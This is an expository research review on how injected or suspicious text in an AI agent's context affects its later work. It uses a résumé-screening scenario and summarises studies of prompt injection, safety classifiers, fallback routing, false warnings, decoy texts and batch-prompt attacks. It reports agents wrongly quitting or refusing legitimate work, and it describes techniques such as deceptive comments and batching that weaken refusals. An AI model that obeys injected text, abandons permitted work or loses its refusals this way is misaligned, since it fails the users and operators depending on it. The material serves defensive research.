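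These refusals come with a code that distinguishes them from refusals the model writes itself, which look like ordinary answers. A researcher could use the code to count the two kinds separately and avoid the ambiguity in the ChatGPT experiment. The code also matters to the operator of the screening agent, because the API reports a classifier refusal as a successful response. A program that checks only for technical errors would not detect that an applicant had received no assessment.

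Some repeated refusals only look like a carryover effect. One classifier blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that asking the model to fill in a "reasoning" field can trigger it. If the employer's instructions contain such a field, the agent could be blocked on application 10 regardless of what was in application 9. A control session would reveal this, because the same refusals would occur there.

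### Another model takes over

A restriction can change later answers without causing any further refusals. In Claude's apps, the software reruns a flagged request on a less capable model by default and tells the user about the switch. For Claude Opus 5.5, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. Anthropic's more capable Fable models use the same two fallbacks, and the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says users should expect frequent switches even in cybersecurity work.

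The less capable model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. After the switch, the classifier may flag the conversation again if the original request is still in it, so Anthropic suggests editing that request first.

Developers who use the API have to turn on fallback models themselves. Once a conversation has moved to a fallback model, the API sends later requests in that conversation straight to that model for about an hour. Anthropic calls this sticky routing and says it is meant to avoid paying on every turn for an attempt that would predictably fail.

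The API stores the name of the fallback model and a hash of the conversation so far, which is a short code computed from the text. This is a documented session flag, but it is tied to the session's wording, so if the operator edits the early part of the conversation, the hash changes and the record should no longer match. The API also does not guarantee sticky routing and may try the original model again at any time.

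The hidden instruction in application 9 does not obviously match any of Anthropic's published categories, which include cyber harm, biological harm and the development of competing AI models. A résumé from a security specialist that quotes working attack code is more likely to trigger the safety software. If the operator has turned on fallback models, applications 10 to 50 could then all go to a different model.

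A different model would assess the later applicants, and it might score them more harshly or miss more hidden instructions. Counting refusals would not reveal the change, because every applicant would still receive an assessment. The operator can detect it by recording the model name that the API includes in every response.

Safety software can switch models for only part of a session. In September 2025, OpenAI was testing software that moved emotionally sensitive ChatGPT conversations to another model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the software chose a model for each message and that any switch was temporary. A month later, OpenAI (2025) described redirecting the "sensitive parts" of conversations, which also implies a shorter restriction than the one in Claude's apps.

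### Ending the conversation

A product can also close a session. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat apps, mainly as part of its research into whether AI systems might have welfare. The model decides to end the conversation, and the software then blocks new messages in it.

Claude may end a conversation only after several attempts to redirect a harmful or abusive conversation have failed, or when the user asks it to. One hidden instruction in a résumé would not meet that standard. The user's other conversations continue normally, and the user can start a new one immediately. The user can also edit an earlier message to create a new branch of the closed conversation, so they don't lose the work in it.

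### Restrictions attached to an account

Opening a new session doesn't lift restrictions that the provider has placed on the account. In June 2026, OpenAI said that if its software had flagged many recent cybersecurity or biology requests from an account as risky, all of that account's requests could face extra checks, including those on other subjects. The checks applied to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. Once GPT-5.6 was available in ChatGPT, activity in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, could lead to checks in ChatGPT, and vice versa.

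These checks delayed answers and withheld any that failed, so a harmless request would normally succeed after a wait. They ended once recent activity no longer met OpenAI's criteria and the temporary period was over. New risky requests could extend that period, and OpenAI gave no fixed length for it.

By the end of July, OpenAI's help page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, no longer mentioned account-level checks. The new version describes only checks that run on some requests and doesn't explain whether the practice changed or only the description. A change in practice is plausible, because OpenAI had already said in *Cyber Safety*, written when GPT-5.3-Codex was new, that it planned to replace account-level checks with request-level ones in most cases.

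OpenAI still documents restrictions that outlast a session for API models with strong cybersecurity abilities. It may temporarily revoke access when suspicious activity passes a threshold. *Cybersecurity checks* refers to a seven-day period, although customers can appeal for earlier access. If a company gives each user a separate identifier, OpenAI can restrict one user after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company can block an identifier from all future GPT-5 requests for violations it detects with high confidence, and it has no way to unblock that identifier.

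The screening agent sends the applicants' words to the provider as part of the employer's traffic. Attack code in several résumés could therefore count against the employer, who didn't write it. OpenAI does not publish the thresholds, but it expects them to affect only a small share of traffic.

With GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, an outside flag can also change how the model itself behaves. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company trained Astra so that its limits can be tightened for users flagged as potentially high risk. Astra then refuses more of the requests that have both harmless and harmful uses. This is the closest documented feature to a model that stays on alert, but the flag is stored outside the model, as a label on the user.

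Such a feature would complicate the deletion test. The refusals would look like the model's own caution because the model would write them, but they would continue even after a researcher deleted the hostile text. To study the model's response to the text, the researcher would need an account without the flag.

Other safety information can pass from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "safety context", a safeguard that combines safety signals from several conversations. OpenAI evaluated it on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, in which often no single message reveals the danger. The safeguard could help the product recognise a person at risk, but it also means that a new chat may carry over safety signals from earlier ones.

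### What a new session clears

Opening a new chat was the only remedy that worked for DeVilling, who received no account warning during the 30 exposed sessions and saw no sign that the restrictions were getting stricter. All ten control sessions succeeded on the same day, but the paper doesn't report whether any of them came after an exposed session. If they all came first, their success would not show that a new chat clears the block.

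Deleting the flagged text is enough to lift some of the other restrictions, but not all of them. The entry for sticky routing is an inference from Anthropic's description of the stored hash.

| Restriction | If the user or operator removes the flagged text | In a new session |
|---|---|---|
| Image block in ChatGPT, November 2025 | Untested | Ends, according to DeVilling |
| Classifier refusals in Anthropic's API | End | End |
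| Model switch in Claude's apps | Continues until the user switches back | Ends |
| Sticky routing in Anthropic's API | Should end, because the hash changes | Should end, for the same reason |
| Conversation ended by Claude | An edited message opens a new branch | Ends |
| Revoked access to OpenAI's API | Continues | Continues |

Starting a new session ends a classifier's refusals only if the new session doesn't contain the flagged material. If the operator restarts the batch at application 9, the classifier will read the same résumé and may block the session again. Notes saved from an earlier session can also trigger a block if they quote the flagged material, because Anthropic's classifiers read memory too.

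## Suspicious content that makes an agent stop its work

The provider's safety software can end the screening agent's session, but the model can also stop work on its own after reading something suspicious. If the hidden instruction in application 9 makes the model stop, the attack has failed, but 41 other applicants may not be assessed.

### What an agent can do with an injection

The agent can react to application 9 in at least five ways. It can obey the hidden instruction and rank the applicant first. It can ignore the instruction without comment and assess the rest of the résumé as usual. It can report the instruction and still assess the applicant. It can also skip the application or abandon the whole batch.

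These reactions leave different material in the context window. If the agent silently ignores the instruction, the window holds the hostile text and an ordinary assessment. If the agent reports the instruction, the window also holds a warning in the agent's own words, which later assessments can imitate. If the agent abandons the batch, it writes no later assessments, so a study that examined only finished assessments would find no carryover effect.

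*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why stopping is a poor defence against injections. Refusing is enough when a user asks for something harmful. But if the attack arrives in a document, the user's request is legitimate and the document often contains information the agent needs, so the agent has to ignore the injected instruction and keep using the text around it.

### How a low attack rate can hide an agent that quits

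Researchers who test agents against injections commonly report three rates. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the injected instruction. Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task. Benign utility is the share of tasks it completes when there is no attack.

Suppose two agents each assess 100 applications that contain injections, one application per run. The figures are invented.

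| | Obeys the injection | Completes the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that keeps working | 4 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Agent that quits when suspicious | 0 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

The agent that quits is safer if attack success is the only measure, but a program that did nothing would score just as well. Benign utility might not reveal the problem either, because this agent could work normally on clean applications.

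Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, note that utility under attack and attack success rate often rise and fall together. They therefore divide the attack success rate by utility under attack, which gives the number of successful attacks per completed task. The ratio is 4.7% for the agent that keeps working and zero for the one that quits, so the agent that quits still scores better.

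A better single measure is the share of runs in which the agent completes the user's task and does not obey the injection. The two published rates don't determine this share, because an agent can complete the task and obey the injection in the same run. In one of He and colleagues' tests, an agent with an existing defence completed 37 of 40 tasks and obeyed the injection in 12, so it must have done both in at least nine.

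For a queue, the result also depends on what counts as a task. If the task is the whole batch, an agent that quits at application 9 scores the same as one that quits at application 49. If each application is a separate run and the agent quits at application 9, applications 10 to 50 never appear in the data. To measure the loss, a researcher would have to count the clean applications the agent leaves unassessed after an attack and compare that count with the one from a control session.

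### Training that teaches an agent to quit

Developers often harden an agent by collecting attacks that work on it and training it to finish the user's task despite them. One common method gives each run a single score, which is 1 if the agent completes the task without obeying the injection and 0 otherwise. An agent that ignores the injection but stops early gets the same score as one that obeys it. He et al. argue that such a score doesn't identify which step was wrong, so agents can learn to quit or refuse whenever a document looks suspicious.

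Their evidence comes from AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Before hardening, Llama 3.1 8B completed 39 of 97 clean tasks. After training with the single score, it completed 29 or 25, depending on which collection of attacks the researchers used. After learning to copy recorded runs instead, it completed 15 or 16. The researchers suggest that the copying method may have made the model refuse or break off when ordinary text contained a command. But they did not count quitting separately from other failures, so some of the loss may be a general decline in ability.

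This kind of wariness is in the model's weights, so it would affect the screening agent from the first application and appear equally in exposed and control sessions. It could produce many false positives without any carryover effect.

PIPETTE, the researchers' own method, tries to teach resistance without quitting. Before acting, the agent writes down whether the latest tool result contains an instruction and whether its planned action serves the user's request. Training also scores each token the agent writes. The researchers compute the token's probability twice, once after adding a note that tells the model to ignore the injection and once after a note that tells it to obey. The score for token *y* is

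*r*(*y*) = log [ *p*(*y* | told to ignore) / *p*(*y* | told to obey) ]

A positive score means that the token fits an agent that ignores the attack and carries on, so training makes it more likely.

The table compares this method with PromptGuard, a separate classifier that checks incoming text. If PromptGuard flags a tool result, the software discards the entire result. The agent is the small open model Qwen3-4B, and the attack imitates the formatting that separates messages in a chat. The researchers tested 420 pairings of a user task and an injection, plus the 97 clean tasks.

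| Defence | Attack success | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| PromptGuard | 0.24% | 16.19% | 63.92% |
| PIPETTE | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

PromptGuard let one attack through, and PIPETTE let through six. But the agent protected by PromptGuard finished only 68 user tasks, about half as many as with no defence, while the agent protected by PIPETTE finished 244. PromptGuard looks excellent on attack success and benign utility, and this drop in finished tasks appears only in utility under attack.

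The agent completed the fewest tasks when the filter was most effective. It completed 16% to 20% of tasks under the three attacks that the filter caught almost every time, and 36% to 38% under two others, which succeeded 20% and 31% of the time. In AgentDojo, the discarded text often contains the data that the agent needs for its task. If a filter discarded one résumé, the employer would lose one assessment, provided the agent then went on to the next résumé.

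Training on the attacks collected for PIPETTE with only the single score raised utility under attack from 31.90% to 45.48%. Adding the written checks raised it to 56.90%, and adding the token scores raised it by about another point. The token scores also raised benign utility from 60.82% to 64.95%, but that is a difference of only four tasks.

The hardened agents sometimes completed fewer tasks than undefended ones. When an attacker kept rewriting the injection, the largest model, Qwen3.6-27B, completed 97.5% of tasks with no defence. After PIPETTE training, it completed 87.5% or 90%, depending on the attacker, but obeyed far fewer injections. These tests used only 40 pairings. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the researchers chose those pairings because simple attacks had already succeeded on them.

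Every run covered one user task. The injected text stayed in the context for the rest of that task, so the results include any effect on its remaining steps but not on later tasks.

### Ignoring an attack or never reading it

A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent never read the injection. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, separated these cases in 460 short runs with GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each of the 20 scenarios, such as finding a financial report or checking a calendar, had a planned sequence of three tools. Rashidi placed the injection in the result of a chosen tool and inferred from the number of tools the agent called whether it had reached the injection. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, with 20 runs per row.

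| Position of the injection | Obeyed | Reached but not obeyed | Never reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tool result | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Second tool result | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Third tool result | 2 | 5 | 13 |

The attack success rate fell from 60% to 10%, mostly because the agent often finished before calling the later tools. When the agent did reach the injection, it also obeyed less often, in 2 of 7 runs compared with 12 of 18. Rashidi suggests that earlier harmless results give the agent a firmer sense of its task, but seven runs are too few to establish this.

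Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed an injection. Haiku called no tools in nine of the 20 runs with an injection in the first tool result, and in nine of the 20 runs without an injection, so the attack did not cause this avoidance. In one calendar scenario, it described the user's meetings without looking at the calendar. The study scored only whether attacks succeeded, so a run with an unsupported answer like this one counted as safe.

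Rashidi warns that the rate of successful attacks on Haiku would rise towards GPT-4o-mini's 60% if its job forced it to use tools every time. None of the 11 runs in which Haiku used a tool led to a successful attack, so the data don't support so large a rise. The general warning is still sound, because an agent that avoids its tools is hard to attack through them but also not very useful.

In some runs, Haiku ignored the injection without mentioning it. In a permissions audit, for example, the injection told Haiku to change someone's access, and Haiku reported that the audit was complete and needed no action. Rashidi distinguishes principled rejection, in which the agent recognises the instruction as illegitimate, from incidental bypass, in which the instruction doesn't fit what the agent is doing. When the agent doesn't mention the instruction, its reply doesn't show which of the two occurred.

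An agent that rejected the instruction as hostile could be warier of later items than one that passed over it, because the second agent may never have registered the instruction as hostile. Rashidi's runs don't test this, since they ended with the current task. If the agent doesn't mention the instruction, the employer also never learns that the applicant tried to manipulate the assessment.

### False warnings that stop legitimate work

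An attacker may want the agent to stop. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) tested this with 63 tasks from AgentAbstain, a benchmark that measures whether agents know when not to act. The agent should have completed all 63, but Xiao added a false warning to a document or record that it would read in each task. The warning announced a compliance hold and included a statement that it came from an unverified outside source. The official records still showed that the work could go ahead. The warning reached the agent in 51 tasks, and the software dropped it in the other 12.

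Each of three models did every task with and without the warning. Xiao counted a wrongful stop when the agent passed a task without the warning but failed it with the warning. Xiao then repeated all the tasks with a caution-first instruction, which told the agent to look for any sign of risk and to stop and report it if it found one.

| Model | Wrongful stops, original instructions | Wrongful stops, caution-first | Clean tasks completed, original → caution-first |
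|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% | 96% → 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% | 98% → 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% | 88% → 71% |

The instruction backfired most in Gemini, which had been the hardest model to stop under the original instructions. Tests on clean tasks would not have shown this, because Gemini completed as many of them as before.

The wrongful-stop figures understate the effect on GPT-5.4. A stop counts as wrongful only if the model passes the clean version of the task, and GPT-5.4 also failed more clean versions under the caution-first instruction. Out of 51 tasks, the number completed despite a warning fell by 17 for GPT-5.4, 26 for DeepSeek and 41 for Gemini, so Gemini's drop was still the largest and GPT-5.4's the smallest. Results from three models are only weak evidence that robust models are generally more vulnerable to such an instruction.

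Another possible explanation for Gemini's result is that it followed the instruction most faithfully. Agents were told to stop at any warning, and the file contained one, so an agent that stopped was doing what its operator had asked. In one run, DeepSeek noticed that the file's official status was "approved", pointed out the contradiction and stopped anyway. Either way, the practical problem is that anyone who can write into a document can halt the work.

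Xiao's remedy, called Verify-Before-Abstain, labels each record with how trustworthy its source is and gives the agent a rule. If a warning comes only from an unverified source, the agent must look for support in official records or in the content itself. It stops if it finds support and otherwise continues. The table shows how many tasks with false warnings the agents completed under each set of instructions.

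| Tasks | Model | Original | Caution-first | Verify-Before-Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document analysis (15) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80% | 27% | 100% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 67% | 33% | 73% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| Publishing (16) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69% | 19% | 75% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 50% | 31% | 38% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 38% | 75% |

The rule did better than the caution-first instruction in all six comparisons. Its benefit over the original instructions was much smaller, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini did worse on publishing tasks with the rule than without it. Most of the apparent recovery came from undoing the harm that the caution-first instruction had caused.

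Forged labels had little effect in document analysis. When the false warning was labeled authoritative, the agents stopped in 0% to 20% of cases, compared with 0% to 27% when the labels were honest. When Xiao also changed the official records, which made stopping the right decision, the agents stopped in at least 93% of cases. Xiao supplied the honest labels in these experiments, but a real system would need a reliable way to produce them.

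The wording of a warning can affect whether an agent stops, even when the risk is the same. In seven document tasks, Xiao described the same legal hold either in alarmed language or as plain facts, and the agent should have stopped both times. DeepSeek always stopped for the alarmed version and never for the plain one. The other two models showed the same tendency, but the pattern was inconsistent in the publishing tasks. If the screening agent also reacts to alarming words, a résumé that describes work on fraud or security incidents could make it stop when there is no attack.

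A false notice in one résumé could therefore stop the screening agent, especially if the employer has told it to be careful. Xiao measured only whether the agent completed the task that contained the warning, so we don't know whether the agent would also hesitate over the next applicant.

### Stopping an agent on purpose

Tracebit, a security company that sells decoys for catching intruders, has used the same weakness as a defence. For *Context Bombs* (2026), it built a test account on Amazon's cloud platform with about 300 resources and ten deliberate attack routes. It gave AI agents limited access and told them to do as much as they could without destroying anything. In one half of the comparison, a decoy password store held a short text on a sensitive subject, written to trigger a safety refusal.

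Across 152 runs with five models, the agents completed at least one attack route in 91% of runs in the clean account and 15% of runs with the planted text. They gained full administrator access in 57% of the clean runs and 5% of the runs with planted text. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 93% to zero. These agents were carrying out attacks, so the defender wanted them to stop.

The size of the effect doesn't carry over to ordinary suspicious text, because Tracebit screened many candidate texts and kept those that worked. Texts that caused a refusal on their own mostly failed to stop an agent that had read tens of thousands of tokens. The most effective subjects also depended on the provider. Sensitive biology stopped Claude and Gemini, while politically sensitive Chinese topics worked best on Chinese models run by Chinese providers.

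The results combine refusals by the models with blocks by the providers. Tracebit's illustration of a halted run shows an error message from DeepSeek's service, which suggests that software outside the model ended the run. The clean account contained no decoy, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the planted text from the effect of the decoy that held it. A harmless decoy would have been a better control, although the presence of a decoy alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Tracebit has a commercial interest in the result because it now offers the technique to customers.

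Tracebit's follow-up, *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), is closer to Xiao's experiment. It excluded refusals and provider blocks, and both conditions contained ordinary decoys. One technique was to plant a fake security report that described real targets as traps. With four of the seven models, runs in which the agent reached an objective fell from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. Some agents believed the report and stopped early. A false claim about risk can therefore stop an agent even when no safety rule is involved.

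Both Tracebit studies followed each agent through a single assignment. In the first, the planted text often stopped the agent's progress for the rest of the assignment, but the agents received no unrelated work afterwards.

The same method could disable a legitimate agent. Tracebit took the idea partly from malware containing text that makes AI analysis tools refuse to examine it. An applicant could put similar text in an application to stop a screening agent, and if the employer processes all 50 applications in one session, that one file could halt the batch.

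### A few deceptive comments or a thousand

Hostile text can also change an agent's verdict without stopping its work. In March 2026, the internet company Cloudflare found scripts on its network with thousands of lines of comments assuring AI reviewers that the code was harmless. Cloudflare (2026) then added similar comments to 100 scripts it knew were malicious or abusive and had seven models judge them in a total of 18,400 calls.

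A few comments lowered detection more than many did. In the most vulnerable model, as few as 20 comments lowered it from 90% to 67%. With 1,000 or more, detection in several models returned towards its original level or rose above it, apparently because the repetition looked suspicious. It reached 91% in one model, but in another it stayed below its original level however many comments there were.

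Cloudflare puts more weight on the proportion of comments in a file. The average detection rate was 67.3% without comments, 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the file, and 99% when they made up more than a quarter. But file size could explain much of this, because the same number of comments makes up a smaller share of a larger file. The models missed most malicious files over 3 megabytes, with or without comments, and caught nearly all malicious files under 500 kilobytes.

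All 100 scripts were malicious, so the test can't show whether heavy repetition made the models better at detecting malicious scripts or just more likely to flag any script. The models judged one file at a time, so the results don't show how they would judge the next file.

### Harmless questions among harmful passages

The studies so far used planted text aimed at an AI system. Harmful text can also make a model refuse a harmless question just by appearing alongside the question. This can happen in retrieval-augmented generation, where software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the most relevant passages along with the user's question.

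Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built test prompts with three, five or seven passages, some of them harmful. One prompt paired a question about how to evaluate chest pain with two suitable medical passages and one about a fake medical certificate. Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Llama refused few questions when all the passages were harmless, and it refused more as the number of harmful passages rose. It was most likely to refuse questions about chemistry.

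Some of these refusals may have been correct. The prompt limited the model to the passages provided, and if those were all harmful, they might not have contained the answer. A response stating that the question could not be answered counted as an indirect refusal. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) separates refusals for safety reasons from refusals for lack of information, which would address this problem. But its published examples involve harmful questions, so they don't show how much of the 53.4% was over-refusal.

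Maskey and colleagues also shifted each model's internal numbers towards their average for harmless questions the model had answered. Llama's refusal rate fell to 4.3% with the same passages still in the prompt. The harmful words were therefore not enough to force a refusal, which fits the earlier evidence that shifting a model's internal numbers can switch refusal on or off. Both models are small and old, and the researchers tuned the method on part of the test set.

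Of these experiments, this one is closest to the screening agent's situation, because harmful text about one topic affected the answer to a question about another. But the passages were in the same prompt as the question, and the model had been told to rely on them. To test for carryover, a researcher could ask one question with a harmful passage, then ask an unrelated question with only harmless passages while the earlier exchange stays in the context window. The control session would have a harmless passage in the first exchange.

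## How one item in a shared prompt changes the answers to the others

So far, the screening agent has assessed applications one after another. The employer could instead paste all 50 into one prompt and ask for the assessments in a single reply, a method called batch prompting. The hidden instruction in application 9 is then in the context window while the model writes every assessment, including those of applications 1 to 8.

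### Why operators put items together

Batch prompting saves money because the operator sends the shared prefix, such as the job description and the grading rules, once instead of 50 times. With a prefix of *p* tokens and *n* items of *q* tokens each, the model processes *n*(*p* + *q*) tokens in separate calls and *p* + *nq* in one batch. For a hypothetical 2,000-token prefix and 50 applications of 1,000 tokens each, separate calls take 150,000 tokens and one batch takes 52,000.

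*Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much social scientists can save by batching the texts they label with models. Labelling 100,000 texts on four variables takes 400,000 calls if each call covers one text and one variable. Putting 25 texts and all four variables in each prompt reduces this to 4,000 calls and cuts token costs by over 80%.

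Operators also run many items through one conversation to save tokens, according to *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026). But the software resends the earlier items with every call, so this saves money only if the provider charges less for text it has already processed.

Both methods assume that the answer to an item depends only on that item and the shared prefix. For a batch, this means

*P*(*r*<sub>i</sub> | prefix, *q*<sub>1</sub>, …, *q*<sub>n</sub>) = *P*(*r*<sub>i</sub> | prefix, *q*<sub>i</sub>)

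where *q*<sub>i</sub> is item *i* and *r*<sub>i</sub> is the answer to it. In a session, only earlier items and the answers to them can break this assumption. In a batch, later items can break it too, because the model reads all the items before it writes the first answer.

Batching can leave average accuracy almost unchanged. Pipal and colleagues tested eight models on 3,962 tweets that experts had labelled, and six of the models stayed within 2 percentage points of their single-item accuracy in batches of up to 100. But individual answers can change even when the average doesn't. If batching corrected ten answers in every hundred and made ten others wrong, a fifth of the answers would change but accuracy would stay the same. The study also varied only the size of the batches and did not compare batches with and without a hostile item.

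### An instruction that reaches every answer

Yue and Yao (2025), in *Efficient but Vulnerable*, built BatchSafeBench to test whether one malicious item can control the answers to the others. They grouped 200 maths problems and 200 reading questions into batches of five and added a malicious instruction to one randomly chosen question in each batch. Some instructions told the model to attach something to every answer, such as a website link, and others told it to alter every answer, for instance by subtracting one. Pairing each of the 80 batches with 100 instructions gave 8,000 test prompts.

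The researchers also tried starting the prompt with a warning to treat each question independently. In a further test, the malicious item contained text meant to override that warning. The table shows how often answers from five of the seven models followed the injected instruction.

| Model | No defence | With a warning | With a warning and an attempt to override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 46.2% | 80.9% |
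| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.8% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.8% | 55.4% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.8% | 57.6% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (100 prompts) | 96.8% | 85.7% | 91.5% |

More capable models were often easier to attack, perhaps because they follow instructions more reliably. When the instruction altered the answers, GPT-4o's accuracy on the maths problems fell from 92.0% to 24.6%. Attack success rates were less than 5 percentage points lower for batches of ten than for batches of five.

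These results are from 2025, and all the models now have successors. No one appears to have published a replication with current models, so the rates may no longer be typical.

The independence assumption fails here because the models followed the attack's instruction, not because they became suspicious. None of them refused an attacked batch or marked it as unsafe, even when they ignored the instruction.

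When Yue and Yao used instructions to add hateful statements instead, success rates fell to between 10% and 31% for every model except DeepSeek-R1, and most models refused some batches entirely. In those batches, four harmless questions went unanswered because of the fifth. This is the clearest over-refusal in the study, but Yue and Yao don't report how often it happened. The providers' filters may also have caused some of the refusals.

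The other defence was a probe that read the model's activations at the end of the prompt. It distinguished attacked batches from clean ones with 94% accuracy for Qwen2.5 7B and 98% for Llama 3.2 3B. With attack instructions that were not in the probe's training data, accuracy for Qwen fell only to 92%. The attack was detectable in the models' activations even though their replies never mentioned it. The probe may have detected only an instruction addressed to every answer, so this isn't evidence of alarm.

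Yue and Yao suggest that providers process the items separately whenever the probe detects an attack. Suppose the probe misclassifies 8% of attacked batches and 8% of clean ones. If one batch in 28 contains a hidden instruction, about seven in ten alerts would be false. But with each false alert, the employer would lose only the saving from processing that batch together, and every applicant would still be assessed.

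The researchers also looked for the mechanism in Llama 3.2 3B by replacing the output of individual attention components with values from a contrasting prompt and checking whether the attack still worked. A few components had a strong effect, and these attended mostly to the injected instruction. In this small model, the hostile text seems to influence the other answers at least partly through direct attention to that text, which doesn't require a lasting inner state. The analysis covered only a small set of instructions, all of which were for adding text to answers.

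### Harmless neighbours can weaken a refusal

Harmless items can also change how a model answers a harmful one. In *Safety in Batches?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.3 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on harmful questions that the models almost always refused when each question was asked alone. When a harmful question shared a prompt with harmless ones, the models gave a harmful answer more than 60% of the time on average.

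To test whether the wording around the questions caused the change, the researchers kept that wording but asked only the harmful question. The four models in this check gave harmful answers 1% to 3% of the time. Lengthening a batch with irrelevant text instead of more questions didn't increase the rate either. So the other questions seem to have caused most of the change.

The researchers trained two probes to recognise harmful prompts from the internal numbers of Llama 3.1 8B. The first probe read those numbers at the end of the harmful question and gave a 91% probability that the content was harmful, even in a batch. The second read them at the end of the whole prompt, just before the model starts its reply, and its probability fell from 85% in a batch of two to 17% in a batch of ten.

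The model apparently still registered the harmful question where it occurred, but that information had less and less influence on the model's state at the start of its reply. The activations at the end of the prompt also moved away from the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described. Most of the effect already appeared in small batches. However, the researchers trained the probes on single requests, so a low reading at the end of a batch may partly reflect an unfamiliar kind of prompt.

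Refusals became more common again when a prompt contained more than one harmful question. In batches of 12, GPT-5.3 Chat's rate of harmful answers fell from 52% with one harmful question to 9% with two and zero with three. Llama's rate fell more slowly, from 55% to 32%. One harmful question can therefore make a model more careful about other harmful questions in the same prompt.

We don't know whether harmful questions also make the model more careful about the harmless ones. Kim and colleagues found that a model given a mixed batch might refuse everything, refuse only the harmful question, or answer everything. They counted only harmful answers, so GPT-5.3 Chat's count of zero could mean that it refused only the three harmful questions each time or that it refused all 12.

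The test of their defence has the same gap. They trained two small models on 500 batches to prefer safe replies over unsafe ones, which cut harmful answers to below 1%. The trained models solved maths problems in batches about as well as before, within roughly 2 points, so they hadn't learned to refuse every batch. But those batches contained no harmful question, so the test can't show whether including one would now stop the models from answering the others.

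These results suggest that if the screening agent reads 50 applications in a shared prompt, one hostile application could leave only a weak signal by the end. Batching might then make the model less alert instead of more. But the experiments used openly harmful questions, and a model may handle a hidden instruction differently.

### Does a bad item make the next one look worse or better?

Assessments are usually a matter of degree, so an earlier item can also change the standard a model applies. Psychologists call it assimilation when a judgement moves towards what came before, and contrast when it moves away. After application 9, assimilation would make a slightly odd résumé look manipulated, while contrast would make it look innocent.

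Research on search engines found contrast effects first. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), models graded how relevant documents were to a search query, several at a time. Each batch ended with the same moderately relevant documents, which came after either irrelevant or highly relevant ones. *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models behaved much like human assessors, who tend to grade later documents higher after poor ones and lower after good ones.

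Chen and colleagues then used the same design with GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models on 49 topics. They tried to reduce the effect by giving the models a personality, but no personality worked reliably for all three. An agreeable personality reduced the effect in all eight set-ups with both Llama models and in none with GPT-3.5. Chen and colleagues measured the effect as an absolute difference between average grades, so their figures don't show its direction or allow a comparison with false positives.

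In a case closer to flagging, *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compared how often models flagged toxic replies to online comments with and without the original comment. The rates for Anthropic's Haiku were as follows.

| Comment that the reply answered | Toxic replies flagged, reply alone | Toxic replies flagged, comment shown |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 68% | 69% |
| Civil | 65% | 73% |

This is a contrast effect, but it came mostly from the civil comments, which made a toxic reply stand out. Showing a toxic comment hardly changed the rate. A Qwen model had a larger gap, flagging 17% of toxic replies next to toxic comments and 27% next to civil ones. The gap disappeared when it read the replies alone. A reply to an insult may deserve a different judgement from the same words said unprovoked, whereas independent applicants aren't answering each other. The figures cover only toxic replies, so they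 measure missed detections and not false positives.

Similar effects occur in batches of unrelated items. According to *Judged in Company* (2026), putting items in one prompt makes a model's verdict on each depend on the others.

### Verdicts after up to 50 earlier verdicts

The largest set of figures comes from Temkit, who tested 12 models on three yes-or-no questions: whether code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was healthy. "No" meant rejection. Each model judged 21 items per question, both alone and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier items with correct verdicts already filled in. Those verdicts were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. The models judged each item ten times per condition.

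Judging an item in a shared prompt instead of alone changed its most common verdict in 15.3% of comparisons. The table shows the change in the rate of "no", in percentage points. The figures for ambiguous items are calculated from the coefficients of Temkit's statistical model.

| Earlier verdicts | All items | Ambiguous items |
|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | −11.3 | −20.7 |
| Evenly split | −10.1 | −16.1 |
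| 90% "yes" | −5.3 | −3.9 |

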